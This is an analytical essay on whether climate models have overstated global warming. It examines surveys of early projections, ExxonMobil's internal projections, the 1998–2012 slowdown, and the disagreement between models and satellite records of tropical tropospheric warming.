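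That is a fair description of the timing, but Broecker's forecast that carbon dioxide would eventually overwhelm natural swings came from physics that still holds. Sawyer's 1972 projection, from Britain's Met Office, did well on both measures. Even so, Gavin Schmidt called its accuracy "somewhat fortuitous" in *How good have climate models been at truly predicting the future?* (2019). The early projections are good evidence that scientists understood the direction and rough size of the warming to come, but much weaker evidence about how sensitive the climate is.

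Rasool and Schneider's projection failed because their calculation left out the adjustment of the stratosphere and some absorption of sunlight by water vapour, so it gave a sensitivity of only 0.8°C. Schneider later found these omissions and published the correction in 1975. His 1981 projection with Thompson was far better, though slightly too warm.

### What a split of four to three can show

Hausfather and colleagues found "no evidence" that the models had systematically overestimated or underestimated warming. This is accurate, but it doesn't show that the models were unbiased, because a survey of this size could easily miss a moderate bias.

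Suppose large misses are equally likely to be warm or cold. Among seven misses, only a 7–0 split would be unusual enough to reject this at the 5% level, because a split of 6–1 or wider in either direction happens by chance one time in eight. Now suppose the models were biased, so that each large miss had a three-in-four chance of being warm. All seven would be warm only 13% of the time. Even if the chance were nine in ten, the test would fail to detect the bias more than half the time.

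The seven misses are also far from independent. Hansen's group produced four of them, including three scenarios from a single model. Those three came out too warm or too cool mainly because of the forcing Hansen used. Schneider was an author of two more, and Nordhaus made the seventh.

The successes also overlap, since six of the seven projections from the 1970s used a sensitivity between 2.0 and 2.4°C, according to McKitrick's list. The forecasters had mostly borrowed the number from more detailed models, such as those Manabe built with Richard Wetherald. Because the six projections used nearly the same sensitivity, they are closer to one test of that number than to six separate tests.

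The four-to-three count leaves out small misses, and whether a miss counts as small depends on the projection's length and stated uncertainty. Schneider and Thompson's projection failed because it was about 24% too warm over 36 years, while the IPCC's 1990 projection passed despite being about 37% too warm over 27 years. The IPCC's 1995 projection also passed, with a trend of 0.13°C per decade, roughly half that of the 1990 one. The political scientist Roger Pielke Jr. had complained in 2008 that Schmidt was wrong to call all these projections correct when they disagreed with one another, and he repeated this in the comments under Schmidt's article. This is a good objection to treating "consistent" as "accurate", but it doesn't show that the models were biased, because the two IPCC projections missed in opposite directions.

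### McKitrick's recalculation

McKitrick argued that the survey scored the models too favorably. Mount Pinatubo erupted in 1991 and cooled the planet near the start of the period used for Hansen's scenarios and the 1990 IPCC projection, which made the later warming look steeper. When he removed the effects of volcanoes and El Niño from one temperature record, its 1988–2017 trend fell from 0.20 to 0.15°C per decade. By his test, the 1990 IPCC projection was then too warm, the 1995 one was too cool, and Scenario C matched. Using his verdicts instead of the survey's for these projections changes the split only from 4–3 to 5–3.

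He probably removed too much. By his description, he fitted temperature to volcanoes and El Niño without a term for steady warming from greenhouse gases. Volcanic cooling was strong in the early 1990s and weak afterwards, so he would have counted some of the greenhouse warming as recovery from the eruption.

McKitrick's other main objection is that the implied TCR can look more precise than it is, because it comes from regressing temperature on human-caused forcing, which rises almost continuously. He therefore compared year-to-year changes in temperature with year-to-year changes in forcing. The models were still statistically consistent with observations, but the observed TCR became so uncertain that its range extended below zero. He concluded that the records are too short to give a valid TCR and that the survey is uninformative about the models.

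This goes too far. McKitrick acknowledged that his method discards information about slow responses, and TCR measures a slow response. Year-to-year changes in temperature are mostly weather. Physics also gives an independent reason to expect forcing to raise temperature, so a spurious correlation is less of a danger than with two unrelated series that both happen to rise. His criticism about precision is stronger, and the survey's own ranges support it. Mitchell's skill on implied TCR, for example, could be anywhere from −0.26 to 0.90. But if the data are too poor to confirm the models, they also can't show that the models overstated warming.

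### What Exxon's scientists projected

*Assessing ExxonMobil's global warming projections* (Supran, Rahmstorf and Oreskes, 2023) tested the oil company's private projections using the survey's methods and temperature data up to 2019. These projections are a useful comparison because some critics suspect that academic scientists have an incentive to exaggerate warming, and the company's scientists had no reason to alarm the public.

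"Assessing ExxonMobil's global warming projections" (2023) covers 32 internal documents and 72 peer-reviewed publications by scientists at Exxon and, after a merger in 1999, ExxonMobil. Of these, seven internal memos from 1977 to 1985 and five papers from 1985 to 2003 contained a total of 16 projections that gave both temperatures and carbon dioxide concentrations over time. The company's scientists had built or run the models for 12 of the projections, usually with academic co-authors, and had taken the other four from outside work. All 16 came from energy balance models.

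| | Survey of published projections | Exxon's projections |
|---|---|---|
| Consistent over time | 10 of 17 | 10 of 16 |
| Too much warming | 4 | 2 |
| Too little warming | 3 | 4 |
| Consistent by implied TCR | 14 of 17 | 12 of 16 |
| Average skill on temperature | 0.69 | 0.67 |
| Average projected warming (°C per decade) | 0.19 ± 0.03 | 0.20 ± 0.04 |

The projections that Exxon modelled itself had an average skill of 0.72. The best, from a 1985 publication by Martin Hoffert and Exxon's Brian Flannery, scored 0.99. The lowest score, −0.22, was for a projection that Exxon staff copied from an outside source in 1977. It projected more than twice the warming that occurred, so a prediction of no change would have been closer. An Exxon projection from 1982 scored 0.82 but narrowly failed the consistency test. Supran and colleagues note that projections published without an uncertainty range have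 less room for error in that test.

The average warming rates are better evidence about bias than the counts, because they include every projection and reflect whether each was too high or too low. By McKitrick's figures, the planet warmed by 0.17 to 0.20°C per decade over periods starting between 1988 and 2001. The published projections averaged 0.19°C per decade, with a range of 0.16 to 0.22. If the projections were independent, these figures would rule out an average overstatement of more than about 30% or an average understatement of more than about 20%. Because the projections overlap so much, the true limits are wider. The early projections therefore give reasonable evidence against a systematic overstatement of 50% or more, but almost none against one of 10%.

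Exxon's results don't narrow these limits much, because two of its 16 projections are also in Hausfather's survey, and its scientists worked with academics and read the same literature. The projections also had the same problem with missing gases. Supran and colleagues argued that carbon dioxide alone is a fair stand-in for total forcing because other influences have roughly cancelled over the past 150 years, but that argument is open to Lewis's objection about the years since 1970. When they grouped the projections by graph or table, the three that failed on implied TCR all had too much warming for their forcing, as Lewis would expect.

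The study is more useful for judging whether motives biased the projections. Exxon marked the 1982 briefing as proprietary and circulated it among its managers, who would have wanted to know the real risk to the business. Its scientists projected nearly the same average warming as scientists at universities and government laboratories. If a wish for attention or funding had inflated the university and government projections, Exxon's should have been noticeably lower.

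Supran and Oreskes are not neutral about ExxonMobil. Both disclosed that they had given expert input to lawsuits over climate damage and had supported campaigns to divest from fossil fuel companies. The Rockefeller Family Fund helped pay for the work, according to the University of Miami's record of the paper by Supran and colleagues. These ties are a reason to be careful with their account of the company's intentions, but less so with the scores, which come from public documents and a method that others had already published. Their headline claim that "63 to 83%" of the projections were accurate depends on what is counted, with 10 of 16 projections giving the lower figure and 10 of 12 graphs and tables giving the higher one.

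### Selection, authorship and the years since 2017

Hausfather and colleagues were assessing their own field, and one of them, Schmidt, directed the NASA institute where Hansen's group had produced its 1981 and 1988 projections. Their rules for including a paper depended on what it contained, not on how well it did, which made it harder to tilt the result by choosing favorable papers. Rasool and Schneider's poor projection stayed in. The search missed Hoffert and Flannery's 1985 work, which appears to meet the rules, but including its three scenarios would barely have changed the average skill on temperature.

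The team also published their data and code. McKitrick used them and got the same temperature trends. He found mistakes in the equations of the written supplement, but didn't think they affected any important result.

The 2017 cut-off matters more because the world has warmed quickly since then. Extending the comparison would shrink the errors of projections that were too warm and enlarge those of projections that were too cool. This applies to the 11 projections that ran to 2017; the other six had ended by 2010. RealClimate updates its comparison each year, but of the models in the survey, it does so only for Hansen's 1981 and 1988 projections and for CMIP3, the models behind the 2007 IPCC report. The survey includes nothing newer than CMIP3. In Hausfather's 2025 comparison in Skeptical Science, the latest generation of models reproduced the warming since 1970 less well than earlier ones.

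The scores of the newest projections in the survey depend most on which years are compared. The IPCC's 2001 projection scored 0.81 on temperature, but that score is based on only 16 years of data, and its uncertainty range runs from 0.15 to 0.98.

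## The slowdown of 1998 to 2012 and what a fair comparison requires

Climate models looked most clearly too warm in about 2012. The planet's surface had warmed slowly since 1998, while the average of the CMIP5 models, then the newest generation, had warmed faster. The IPCC's fifth assessment compared 114 CMIP5 runs with HadCRUT4, the temperature record of Britain's Hadley Centre and the University of East Anglia. HadCRUT4 has 100 slightly different versions, which reflect uncertainty in the measurements. *The 'pause' in global warming in historical context* (Lewandowsky, Cowtan and colleagues, 2018) recounts that 111 of the runs warmed faster than every version over 1998–2012.

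### The case that models ran too warm

Fyfe, Gillett and Zwiers, three scientists in Canada, made the strongest statistical case that models had overstated warming. In a 2014 talk, *Overestimated global warming over the past 20 years*, which shared its title with their 2013 paper, they reported that the models had exaggerated the warming of the previous 20 years and missed the slowdown of the previous 15.

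From 2000 to 2014, warming averaged about 0.08°C per decade in the HadCRUT4 temperature record and about 0.20°C per decade in the CMIP5 model average, according to *Revisiting Whether Recent Surface Temperature Trends Agree with the CMIP5 Ensemble* (Lin and Huybers, 2016).

Fyfe and colleagues tested the hypothesis that the observed trend and the models' average trend were really equal. Measurement error, the choice of models and internal variability would produce some difference even if they were, so the researchers calculated how often chance would produce one as large as the observed gap. They estimated the variability in two ways. The first treats the real climate as another model in the collection and uses the differences between models. The second uses the differences between repeated runs of the same model, which mostly differ only in their weather. They rejected the hypothesis for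 only some of the latest periods using the first method, but generally rejected it using the second.

The Pacific Climate Impacts Consortium's *Overestimated global warming over the past 20 years* (2013) lists several possible causes of the mismatch between models and observations: a climate less sensitive than the models, volcanic particles, water vapour in the stratosphere, the sun, and errors in human aerosols. It does not conclude that lower sensitivity was the cause, and says that finding the cause would require more careful comparisons and later temperature records. It also reports that the same models got the warming of 1900–2012 right.

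Lin and Huybers repeated the test with a steadier way of measuring the trend. They fitted a line to the difference between observations and models, and made the line start at the average difference for the years before the period. This cuts the variance of the trend by about two-thirds. The table shows which 15-year periods fail the test for each choice.

| Variability estimated from | Ordinary trend | Steadier trend |
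|---|---|---|
| Differences between models | None, though 1998–2012 comes close | None |
| Repeated runs of one model | Those starting in 1992, 1998, 1999 and 2000 | Those starting in 1998 to 2000 |

Lin and Huybers preferred the test in the top row and found no significant mismatch. But models differ in their sensitivity and forcing as well as their weather, so that test only shows that the observed warming was within the models' range, and it gets easier to pass the more the models disagree. The test in the bottom row is better for judging whether the average model was too warm. Fyfe and colleagues' result mostly holds under that test, so the gap does need an explanation.

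### Air, water and melting ice

One cause of the gap between models and observations is that the model figures use air temperatures everywhere, while the observational records use water temperatures at sea. To work out how much this mattered for the slowdown, Cowtan, Hausfather and colleagues took 84 CMIP5 runs and combined air and sea temperatures in each the way HadCRUT4 does (*Robust comparison of climate models with observations*, 2015).

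Mixing air and water temperatures had a larger effect than the difference between air and water alone. When actual temperatures are averaged, the mixed average warms about 95% as much as the air. When changes from a reference period are averaged, as in HadCRUT4, it warms 91% as much under a high-emission scenario. The extra loss occurs where sea ice melts. While a patch of ocean is frozen, it is represented by the air above it, which may be several degrees warmer than it was in the reference period. Once the ice melts, the patch is represented by the water, and it appears to cool because the water was already near freezing under the ice and has barely warmed since.

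Treating the models the same way narrowed the gap for 2009–2013 by 0.056°C, or 27% of the total gap of about 0.21°C. With air temperatures alone, the observations for 2011 to 2013 were below the range that covers 90% of the runs. With mixed temperatures, they were at the bottom of that range in 2011 and 2012 and inside it in 2013.

### Arctic gaps and the change from ships to buoys

The temperature records were also incomplete. HadCRUT4 leaves out much of the high Arctic, which is warming especially fast. Kevin Cowtan and Robert Way filled in the missing areas in 2013. According to an Independent article reproduced by Skeptical Science, temperatures had continued to rise as fast as in previous decades.

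The correction for areas without temperature data is smaller over longer periods. In Cowtan and colleagues' simulations, leaving out those areas lowers the 1975–2014 trend by only about 0.013°C per decade. The effect was probably larger after 1998 because Arctic warming had accelerated. But the Arctic also warmed faster than the models projected, so including it adds an underestimate that offsets some of the models' excess warming elsewhere. The projected and observed global averages then agree better, even though the models are no more accurate in either place.

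Buoys gradually replaced ships for measuring sea temperature. Because ships tend to report slightly warmer water, a record that ignores the change drifts too cool. When Thomas Karl's team at NOAA corrected for it in 2015, they found a global trend of 0.116°C per decade for 2000–2014, compared with 0.076°C in HadCRUT4. Lin and Huybers noticed that this was higher than the trend in any of HadCRUT4's 100 versions, so either those versions understated the uncertainty or Karl's team had corrected too much.

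Later evidence favours Karl. IEAGHG's *Has Global Warming Slowed Over The Last Decade or Not* (2017) reports that NOAA's updated sea record raised the 19-year ocean warming trend from 0.07 to 0.12°C per decade. The new trend generally agrees with separate records from buoys, satellites and Argo floats (drifting instruments that measure ocean temperature). Each of these records uses one kind of instrument throughout, so the switch from ships to buoys does not affect them.

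### Volcanoes, the sun and aerosols

CMIP5 modellers got some of their inputs wrong. They included no volcanic forcing for 2001–2005, for example, although a series of moderate eruptions cooled the planet slightly in the early 2000s. The sun was also weaker than they assumed.

In 2014 Gavin Schmidt and two colleagues estimated how more accurate inputs would have changed the models' projections. According to Cowtan and colleagues, the updated inputs for volcanoes, the sun and greenhouse gases account for another 27% of the 2009–2013 gap between projected and observed temperatures, or 41% if human aerosols are included. This part of the gap comes from errors in the inputs rather than in the models' physics.

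| Source of the gap in 2009–2013 | Share | °C (rounded) |
|---|---|---|
| Comparing air with a mix of air and water | 27% | 0.06 |
| Volcanoes, sun and greenhouse gases | 27% | 0.06 |
| Human aerosols | 14% | 0.03 |
| Everything else | 32% | 0.07 |
| Total | 100% | 0.21 |

The estimate in the aerosol row is the least certain. Other studies found that aerosols had a negligible effect on the slowdown or even added some warming, though they left out nitrate particles, which Schmidt included.

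The volcanic and solar row is also open to some doubt. Schmidt's team used a simple formula to convert the changes in forcing into temperature, rather than rerunning the CMIP5 models. Peter Thorne and colleagues ran a full model many times with updated forcing and found no detectable reduction in its recent warming. They tested only one model, but a rerun is the better method. Santer (2017) claims more cautiously that wrong forcings after 2000 "partly" explain the models' excess warming in the air above the surface.

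### The cool Pacific

Much of the remaining difference probably comes from the Pacific. The Interdecadal Pacific Oscillation is a slow swing in the ocean's surface temperature, and each phase can last for decades. It was in its cool phase during the slowdown, with strong trade winds and a cool tropical Pacific.

In 2013, Yu Kosaka and Shang-Ping Xie tested how the eastern equatorial Pacific influences global temperature. They held a model's temperatures in that region close to the observed ones and let it calculate the rest of the world. According to Lin and Huybers, the model's global temperature then varied much as the real one did.

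*Making sense of the early-2000s warming slowdown* (Fyfe, Meehl and colleagues, 2016) reports that in 10 of 262 ordinary CMIP5 runs, the oscillation happened to be in the same phase as in the real Pacific, and those runs reproduced the slow warming. Lewandowsky and colleagues cite another study, which found that runs with a slowdown warm just as much by the end of the century as runs without one.

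This is good evidence that a cool Pacific can slow global warming for a decade or more, but it doesn't show why the Pacific cooled. The models have a real error if greenhouse gases or aerosols helped to cool it in a way the models don't simulate, but the slowdown doesn't count against them if the Pacific cooled by chance.

Some evidence suggests an error in the models. The eastern equatorial Pacific warmed more in every CMIP5 run than in reality. Lin and Huybers also examined individual runs with low global trends. Most had unusually little warming over the northern continents, whereas in reality the far north warmed quickly and the tropics lagged. These runs matched the global trend but not the regional pattern of warming. Lewandowsky and colleagues wrote that there is "no evidence of model response error", which is too strong given the mismatch in the Pacific.

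### Choosing a reference period

Climate models differ in the absolute temperature they simulate for the planet, so researchers have to align a model's output with the observed record before plotting them on the same graph. They usually choose a reference period and subtract each series' average over that period. The choice of period can create or remove a gap between the two series.

Suppose a model warms by 0.1°C every five years. The real world warms at the same rate, except that a run of El Niños makes the first five years 0.1°C warmer than they would otherwise be. The table shows the two series lined up in two ways.

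| Years | Model, from 1981–85 | Observed, from 1981–85 | Model, from 1991–95 | Observed, from 1991–95 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1981–85 | 0.0 | 0.0 | −0.2 | −0.1 |
| 1986–90 | 0.1 | 0.0 | −0.1 | −0.1 |
| 1991–95 | 0.2 | 0.1 | 0.0 | 0.0 |
| 1996–2000 | 0.3 | 0.2 | 0.1 | 0.1 |
| 2001–05 | 0.4 | 0.3 | 0.2 | 0.2 |
| 2006–10 | 0.5 | 0.4 | 0.3 | 0.3 |

With 1981–85 as the reference period, the model is 0.1°C too warm for 25 years in a row. Changing the reference period to 1991–95 makes it match the observations exactly over those same 25 years, although neither the climate nor the model has changed.

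A reference period of 20 or 30 years reduces the problem, because one warm spell has less effect on a longer average. Comparing trends avoids it, because the choice of reference period doesn't change a trend. In this example, the observed trend over all 30 years is 0.17°C per decade and the model's is 0.20°C.

The choice of reference period can matter even when the period is long. Cowtan and colleagues used 1961–1990, which ends before the slowdown. Lewandowsky and colleagues used 1981–2010 because the sea temperature records agree best over those years. That is a reasonable basis for the choice, but the period includes most of the slowdown. Aligning modelled and observed temperatures over years when they were already diverging makes the final gap look smaller. This affects their temperature graphs but not their tests, which use trends.

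### Short trends and start dates

Trends have a weakness of their own, which is that short ones are mostly weather. Lin and Huybers give the formula for how much a trend varies by chance:

variance of the trend = 12σ² / (L³ − L)

L is the number of years and σ is the typical size of the natural ups and downs from year to year. Because L is cubed, a slightly longer period makes the measured trend much more precise. The table assumes a σ of 0.1°C and a true warming rate of 0.20°C per decade, and gives the range that would contain about 95% of measured trends.

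| Length of trend | Measured trend (°C per decade) |
|---|---|
| 5 years | −0.43 to 0.83 |
| 10 years | −0.02 to 0.42 |
| 15 years | 0.08 to 0.32 |
| 20 years | 0.12 to 0.28 |
| 30 years | 0.16 to 0.24 |

A decade with no warming is compatible with steady warming of 0.2°C per decade. At 15 years the range excludes zero, which is a good reason to treat 15 years as a bare minimum in practice. The real ranges are wider, because the formula treats each year's weather as independent, while a cool Pacific can last longer than the whole period. Even by the formula, 15 years is too short to distinguish a model that warms at 0.20°C per decade from one that warms at 0.25°C.

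The first and last years of a series influence its trend more than the years in the middle. If an El Niño adds 0.2°C to the first year, the trend falls by 0.05°C per decade in a 15-year series and by about 0.01°C per decade in a 30-year series. 1998 had a very strong El Niño, so people who dispute the slowdown often say that starting there was cherry-picking.

The gap between modeled and observed warming doesn't depend on starting with the El Niño of 1998, though its size changes a good deal when the start moves by two years. In Lin and Huybers' figures, the CMIP5 average warmed 0.17°C per decade faster than HadCRUT4 from 1998 to 2014. The difference falls to 0.13°C per decade if the comparison starts in 2000 and rises to 0.19°C if it starts in 2002.

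Choosing a period because its trend is low makes an ordinary significance test unreliable, since the test assumes that nobody looked at the data before picking the years. Lewandowsky and colleagues measured the effect by simulating temperatures in which the models were right by construction. The test wrongly found a mismatch about 5% of the time, as it should, when they picked a 15-year trend at random, but nearly half the time when they picked the lowest trend since 1970. In 50 papers that had compared the slowdown with models, 54% of the trends were the lowest since modern warming began.

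They then tested the real data as it stood in each year from 2007 to 2016. They found significant evidence of a mismatch in 2011 to 2013, but none in any year once they allowed for the choice of period. However, they estimated natural variability by subtracting the average of the models from observations since 1880. As they acknowledge, what remains includes the models' own errors, which makes a mismatch harder to detect. It is fair to conclude that the evidence against the models was weaker than it looked in 2013, but not that the models were right.

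### Was there a slowdown at all?

People arguing about the "pause" were asking at least three different questions: whether warming had stopped, whether it had slowed, and whether it had fallen behind the models. Observed warming can fall behind the models without slowing if the projected warming speeds up. In *What's left of the warming pause*, Medhaug and Fischer (2017) describe how the definition shifted over time and warn against "making a non-issue into the next big thing".

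Warming did not stop between 1998 and 2012, although it was easy to think so in early 2012. HadCRUT3, the temperature record in use then, showed very slight cooling since 1998. HadCRUT4 replaced it later that year and showed warming.

Scientists disagreed about which earlier period to compare the new century with. In 2015, Karl and colleagues compared it with 1950–1999 and wrote that their corrected record did "not support the notion of a 'slowdown'" (quoted in Climate Lab Book's *Making sense of the early-2000s warming slowdown*). Fyfe and colleagues objected that this half-century includes the 1950s and 1960s, when cooling from sulphate pollution roughly cancelled the warming from greenhouse gases, so warming in almost any recent period would look fast by comparison. They compared 2001–2014 with 1972–2001 instead and found significantly slower warming in the later period, even in the corrected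 data. Satellites, which have few gaps in the Arctic, also showed a slowdown in the lower atmosphere.

Both comparisons are skewed. Fyfe and colleagues say that natural influences sped up the warming of 1972–2001, so their standard was too high, for much the same reason that Karl's was too low. The warming rate did fall compared with the decades just before, but partly because the earlier rate was unusually high, and the underlying human-caused warming need not have slowed at all.

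The climatologist Michael Mann co-wrote both the 2016 paper that defended the claim that warming had slowed and the 2018 paper by Lewandowsky and colleagues, which found no robust evidence that observations had diverged from the models. These positions are compatible, because one is about whether warming slowed and the other is about whether it fell behind the models.

### Would anyone have looked if the models had run cool?

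A critic could reply that scientists looked for and found all these corrections because the models were too warm, and this is largely true. Fyfe and colleagues wrote that the mismatch "focused attention on a compelling science problem", and researchers had published more than 200 papers on the slowdown by the end of 2017. For years before Cowtan's team measured the effect, scientists had commonly compared the models' air temperatures with records that mix air and sea surface temperatures. If people search for errors only when models run warm, they will tend to find errors that make the models look better, even if every correction is valid.

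We can test this by checking whether scientists keep the corrections when models project too little warming. That test is now possible because the planet has warmed quickly since about 2011. Hausfather wrote in Skeptical Science that observations are now further above the CMIP5 projections than they were below them in 2012.

Mixing air and sea temperatures lowers the CMIP5 average by about 0.05°C in 2022, and the forcing adjustment lowers it by about 0.1°C, according to RealClimate. RealClimate still showed both adjustments in its January 2026 update, even though they now make observations look warmer relative to the models. It is less consistent with CMIP6, where it mentions the mixing only as a caveat to its graphs.

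Schmidt's changes to the forcing give a more mixed result. He corrected two inputs that had made the models too cool, one for greenhouse gases and one for volcanic particles around 1992. But making a model warmer in 1992 also flattens its trend afterwards, so the volcanic correction helped to close the gap with observations too.

Natural variability is the explanation most open to abuse, because people can use it to excuse models that warm too much or too little. So far scientists have applied it fairly evenly to both errors. Hausfather thinks it quite likely that variability contributed to the recent fast warming, just as it did to the slowdown. Carbon Brief's *Claims that climate models overestimate warming are unfounded, study shows* describes how Jochem Marotzke and Piers Forster compared models with observations for every 15-year period since 1900. The models warmed too little in 1927–1941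 and too much in 1998–2012, and Marotzke and Forster attributed both errors to natural fluctuations. Across all the periods, errors in the two directions roughly cancelled, with an average observed trend of 0.086°C per decade and an average modelled trend of 0.088°C. The match is less impressive than it sounds, because most of those years were hindcasts.

If the Pacific slowed warming after 2001, it also added to warming from 1972 to 2001. A model that matched the earlier warming with greenhouse gases and other forcings alone would therefore be somewhat too sensitive. A fair comparison has to account for the Pacific's effect in both periods, including the earlier one, where it counts against the models.

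A comparison that includes both phases avoids the problem. By Hausfather's figures, the CMIP5 average warmed about 10% faster than the observations from 1970 to 2025. He doesn't mention combining the models' air temperatures with their sea surface temperatures. If he used air temperatures alone, switching to water temperatures at sea would lower the models' trend by about 7%. That would leave an excess of about 2%, give or take 5 or 6 percentage points because the correction is uncertain.

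## Satellite measurements of the tropical atmosphere

For CMIP5, the gap between modelled and observed surface warming has nearly closed. A larger gap remains several kilometres up in the tropics, where the average model warms about twice as fast as satellites have measured. This gap has lasted through three generations of models and is the strongest evidence that they warm too much.

### Why the air aloft should warm faster

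Tropical thunderstorms carry warm, moist air upwards. As the air rises, it cools and its water vapour condenses, which releases heat and slows the cooling. Air can hold about 7% more vapour for each degree of warming, so when the sea surface warms, rising air releases more heat on the way up. The air at 10 km therefore warms more than the air near the sea.

Climate models have shown this pattern, often called the tropical hotspot, since 1975, according to Mitchell (2020), a different Mitchell from the one who made the 1970 projection. Its strength varies little between models. Santer, Po-Chedley and colleagues (2021) examined 289 runs of CMIP5 and CMIP6 models in *Using Climate Model Simulations to Constrain Observations*. The troposphere is the lowest layer of the atmosphere, and in these runs its middle and upper parts warmed about 1.6 times as much as the tropical sea surface. Differences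 in sea surface warming explained at least 96% of the differences in this tropospheric warming.

Warming also grows with height in model runs without any forcing, so surface warming from any cause should produce a hotspot. A missing hotspot would mean that the measurements were wrong or that the models mishandled tropical storms. It would not show that something other than greenhouse gases had warmed the planet.

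Roy Spencer and John Christy, who run the satellite record at the University of Alabama in Huntsville (UAH), published the first analysis in 1990. They found a lack of warming above the surface from 1979 to 1988, which Mitchell describes as a great surprise.

### How a satellite measures air temperature

Oxygen molecules emit microwaves, and warmer air emits more of them. Satellites measure this emission at several frequencies between 50 and 60 GHz. At frequencies that oxygen absorbs strongly, only emission from high in the atmosphere escapes to space, while at others, some emission from much lower down also escapes. Each frequency therefore gives the average temperature of a different thick layer. The Department of Commerce describes four layers in the NOAA record, centred at roughly 3, 5, 10 and 17 km.

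The layer centred at 5 km has a tail that reaches into the stratosphere, which has cooled because of ozone loss and rising carbon dioxide. This cooling hides some of the warming below. Researchers remove it by subtracting a share of the stratospheric trend:

corrected trend = 1.15 × middle-layer trend − 0.15 × stratospheric trend

These weights apply to the whole globe. In NOAA's latest record, the middle layer warmed by 0.092°C per decade from 1979 to 2021, and the stratosphere cooled by about 0.24°C per decade. Applying the weights gives a corrected trend of 0.106 + 0.036, or 0.14°C per decade, about 50% more than the raw trend.

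Comparing uncorrected satellite data with uncorrected model output is fair only if the models simulate the right amount of stratospheric cooling. Santer and colleagues found that the stratosphere cooled by 0.26°C per decade over 1979–2000 in CMIP6 models, but by 0.42 to 0.49°C per decade in satellite data. By the formula above, that error would make the models' middle layer look too warm by only 0.02 to 0.03°C per decade. Stratospheric contamination therefore accounts for only a small part of the gap.

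### Why the research groups disagree

No single satellite covers the whole period since 1979, so each group has to combine measurements from more than a dozen. Many of the satellites drifted in their orbits and passed over the same place at a later or earlier hour each year. This shift can look like a change in climate. The instruments' calibration also drifted. When two satellites overlap and disagree, the researchers must decide which one to trust.

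The choice of which satellite to rely on matters most around 2000, when a new type of instrument replaced the old one. *Tropospheric Temperature* (Po-Chedley, Christy and colleagues, 2023) explains that NOAA-14 showed more warming than its successor, NOAA-15. A group that relies on NOAA-14 gets a higher long-term warming trend.

In 2023, NOAA's satellite research centre, STAR, began treating the newest instruments as the standard and working backwards, adjusting each older satellite's data to match. This cut its corrected global trend for 1979–2021 from 0.23 to 0.14°C per decade. In the tropics, STAR's trend went from the highest of the satellite records to the lowest. The table gives corrected trends for the tropical troposphere from 1979 to 2022, as listed by Po-Chedley and colleagues. RSS is the company Remote Sensing Systems, and UW is the University of Washington.

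| Type of record | Trends (°C per decade) |
|---|---|
| Satellites | STAR 0.10, UAH 0.12, RSS 0.16, UW 0.16 |
| Weather balloons | RAOBCORE 0.15, RATPAC 0.18, RICH 0.19 |
| Reanalyses | JRA-55 0.14, ERA5 0.15, MERRA-2 0.17 |
| Median of all ten | 0.15 |

The highest trend is almost twice the lowest. Thermometer records of the surface agree far better than this.

### The case against the models

The critics' argument has three steps:

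1. Models warm the tropical troposphere more than it has really warmed.
2. Neither measurement error nor internal variability explains the difference.
3. The models are therefore too sensitive to greenhouse gases.

*Pervasive Warming Bias in CMIP6 Tropospheric Layers* (McKitrick and Christy, 2020) compared 38 models with observations of the lower and middle troposphere, both in the tropics and globally, over 1979–2014. CMIP6's historical inputs end in 2014, so future scenarios did not affect the result. All 38 models showed more warming than the observations in every comparison, most of them significantly more.

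The average CMIP6 trend for the tropics over those years is 0.30°C per decade, while satellite trends range from 0.10 to 0.20°C per decade, according to Lawrence Livermore National Laboratory's *Internal variability influences model-satellite differences in the rate of tropical tropospheric warming*.

Ending the comparison in 2014 tends to widen the gap, because that year came at the end of the surface slowdown and just before a strong El Niño. But the end date evidently didn't create the mismatch, since all 39 of Spencer's models still warmed too much when he extended the comparison to 2025, past the very warm year of 2024.

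Spencer compared the models with averages of three balloon records, three satellite records and two reanalyses, which hides the highest individual records. When researchers at Livermore counted individual model runs, including repeated runs of the same model, about 10% fell within the full range of satellite trends. That is still a poor result for the models, but not a complete failure.

Models have neither clearly improved nor clearly deteriorated in simulating tropospheric warming, which is disappointing after 15 years of work. The evidence is weak for McKitrick's claim that the problem has "gotten worse over time, not better". In *Persistent differences in simulated and observed tropical tropospheric warming*, Po-Chedley, Santer and colleagues (2024) found that the average simulated tropical trend was 2 to 6 times the observed one in CMIP3, 2 to 3 times in CMIP5 and about twice in CMIP6.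 Revised satellite data probably explain some of that improvement. Santer and colleagues found that CMIP5 and CMIP6 warmed the global troposphere almost equally, by 0.28 and 0.29°C per decade.

### Could the satellites be wrong?

Santer and colleagues checked the satellite temperatures against water vapour and sea surface temperature, which other instruments measure. Warmer air holds more vapour, and the models agree closely on how much more. In CMIP6 runs, vapour over the tropical oceans rises by 5.5% for each degree of warming in the middle and upper troposphere.

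Measured water vapour has increased far more than would be expected from UAH's small warming, by at least ten times the standard deviation among the models. All four sea surface temperature records that the team used also imply more warming higher in the atmosphere than UAH found. These results suggest that UAH's trend is too low.

This test's weakness is that it takes the models' ratios as the standard, and those ratios are part of what the critics dispute. Santer and colleagues reply that models reproduce the same relationships well from one year to the next, a timescale on which instrument drift hardly matters. But they acknowledge that only one group had produced a vapour record long enough to use, and that the vapour trend could be too high instead.

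STAR's revision then made the test harder to interpret. McKitrick argued in the Fraser Institute's *The important climate study you didn’t hear about* that the new STAR record closely matches UAH and supports his 2020 paper. His argument has some force, because two groups using different methods now get nearly the same low trend. With STAR's new temperatures, though, tropical vapour would have risen by about 10% per degree, nearly double the models' figure. Either both groups' temperature trends are too low, the vapour trend is too high, or, as seems least likely, the models are wrong about some fairly basic physics.

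Balloons and GPS satellites offer another check. GPS signals bend as they pass through the atmosphere, by an amount that depends on temperature, and this method isn't subject to the same kind of instrument drift. Santer and colleagues report that both balloons and GPS showed more warming than the microwave satellites over 2002–2018. But GPS data can't be used to check the 1990s, the decade from which STAR's revision removed the most warming.

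Measurement error can therefore explain only part of the gap. Even if the highest satellite trend for 1979–2014 is right, the average model warmed 50% too fast.

### Could it be chance?

The tropical Pacific strongly influences the air above it. Po-Chedley, Santer and colleagues used many runs of a single model that differed only in their weather in *Natural variability contributes to model–satellite differences in tropical tropospheric warming* (2021). Tropospheric trends over 1979–2018 varied widely between runs, and some fell within the satellite range, so chance alone can determine whether a run falls inside that range or well outside it.

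This shows only that chance could explain the gap. In 2022 the team tried to measure its contribution in *Internal variability and forcing influence model–satellite differences*. They used 3,250 samples from climate models to train a statistical method to estimate, from a map of surface temperature trends, how much of the warming aloft came from forcing and how much from internal variability. They trained it on 13 models and tested it on a fourteenth, leaving out each model in turn. They then applied it to the observed map for 1979–2014.

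By this method, forcing warmed the tropical troposphere by an estimated 0.25 ± 0.08°C per decade, and internal variability offset 0.07 ± 0.07°C per decade of that warming. By this estimate, the average CMIP6 model overstated the forced warming by about 20%, not 100%.

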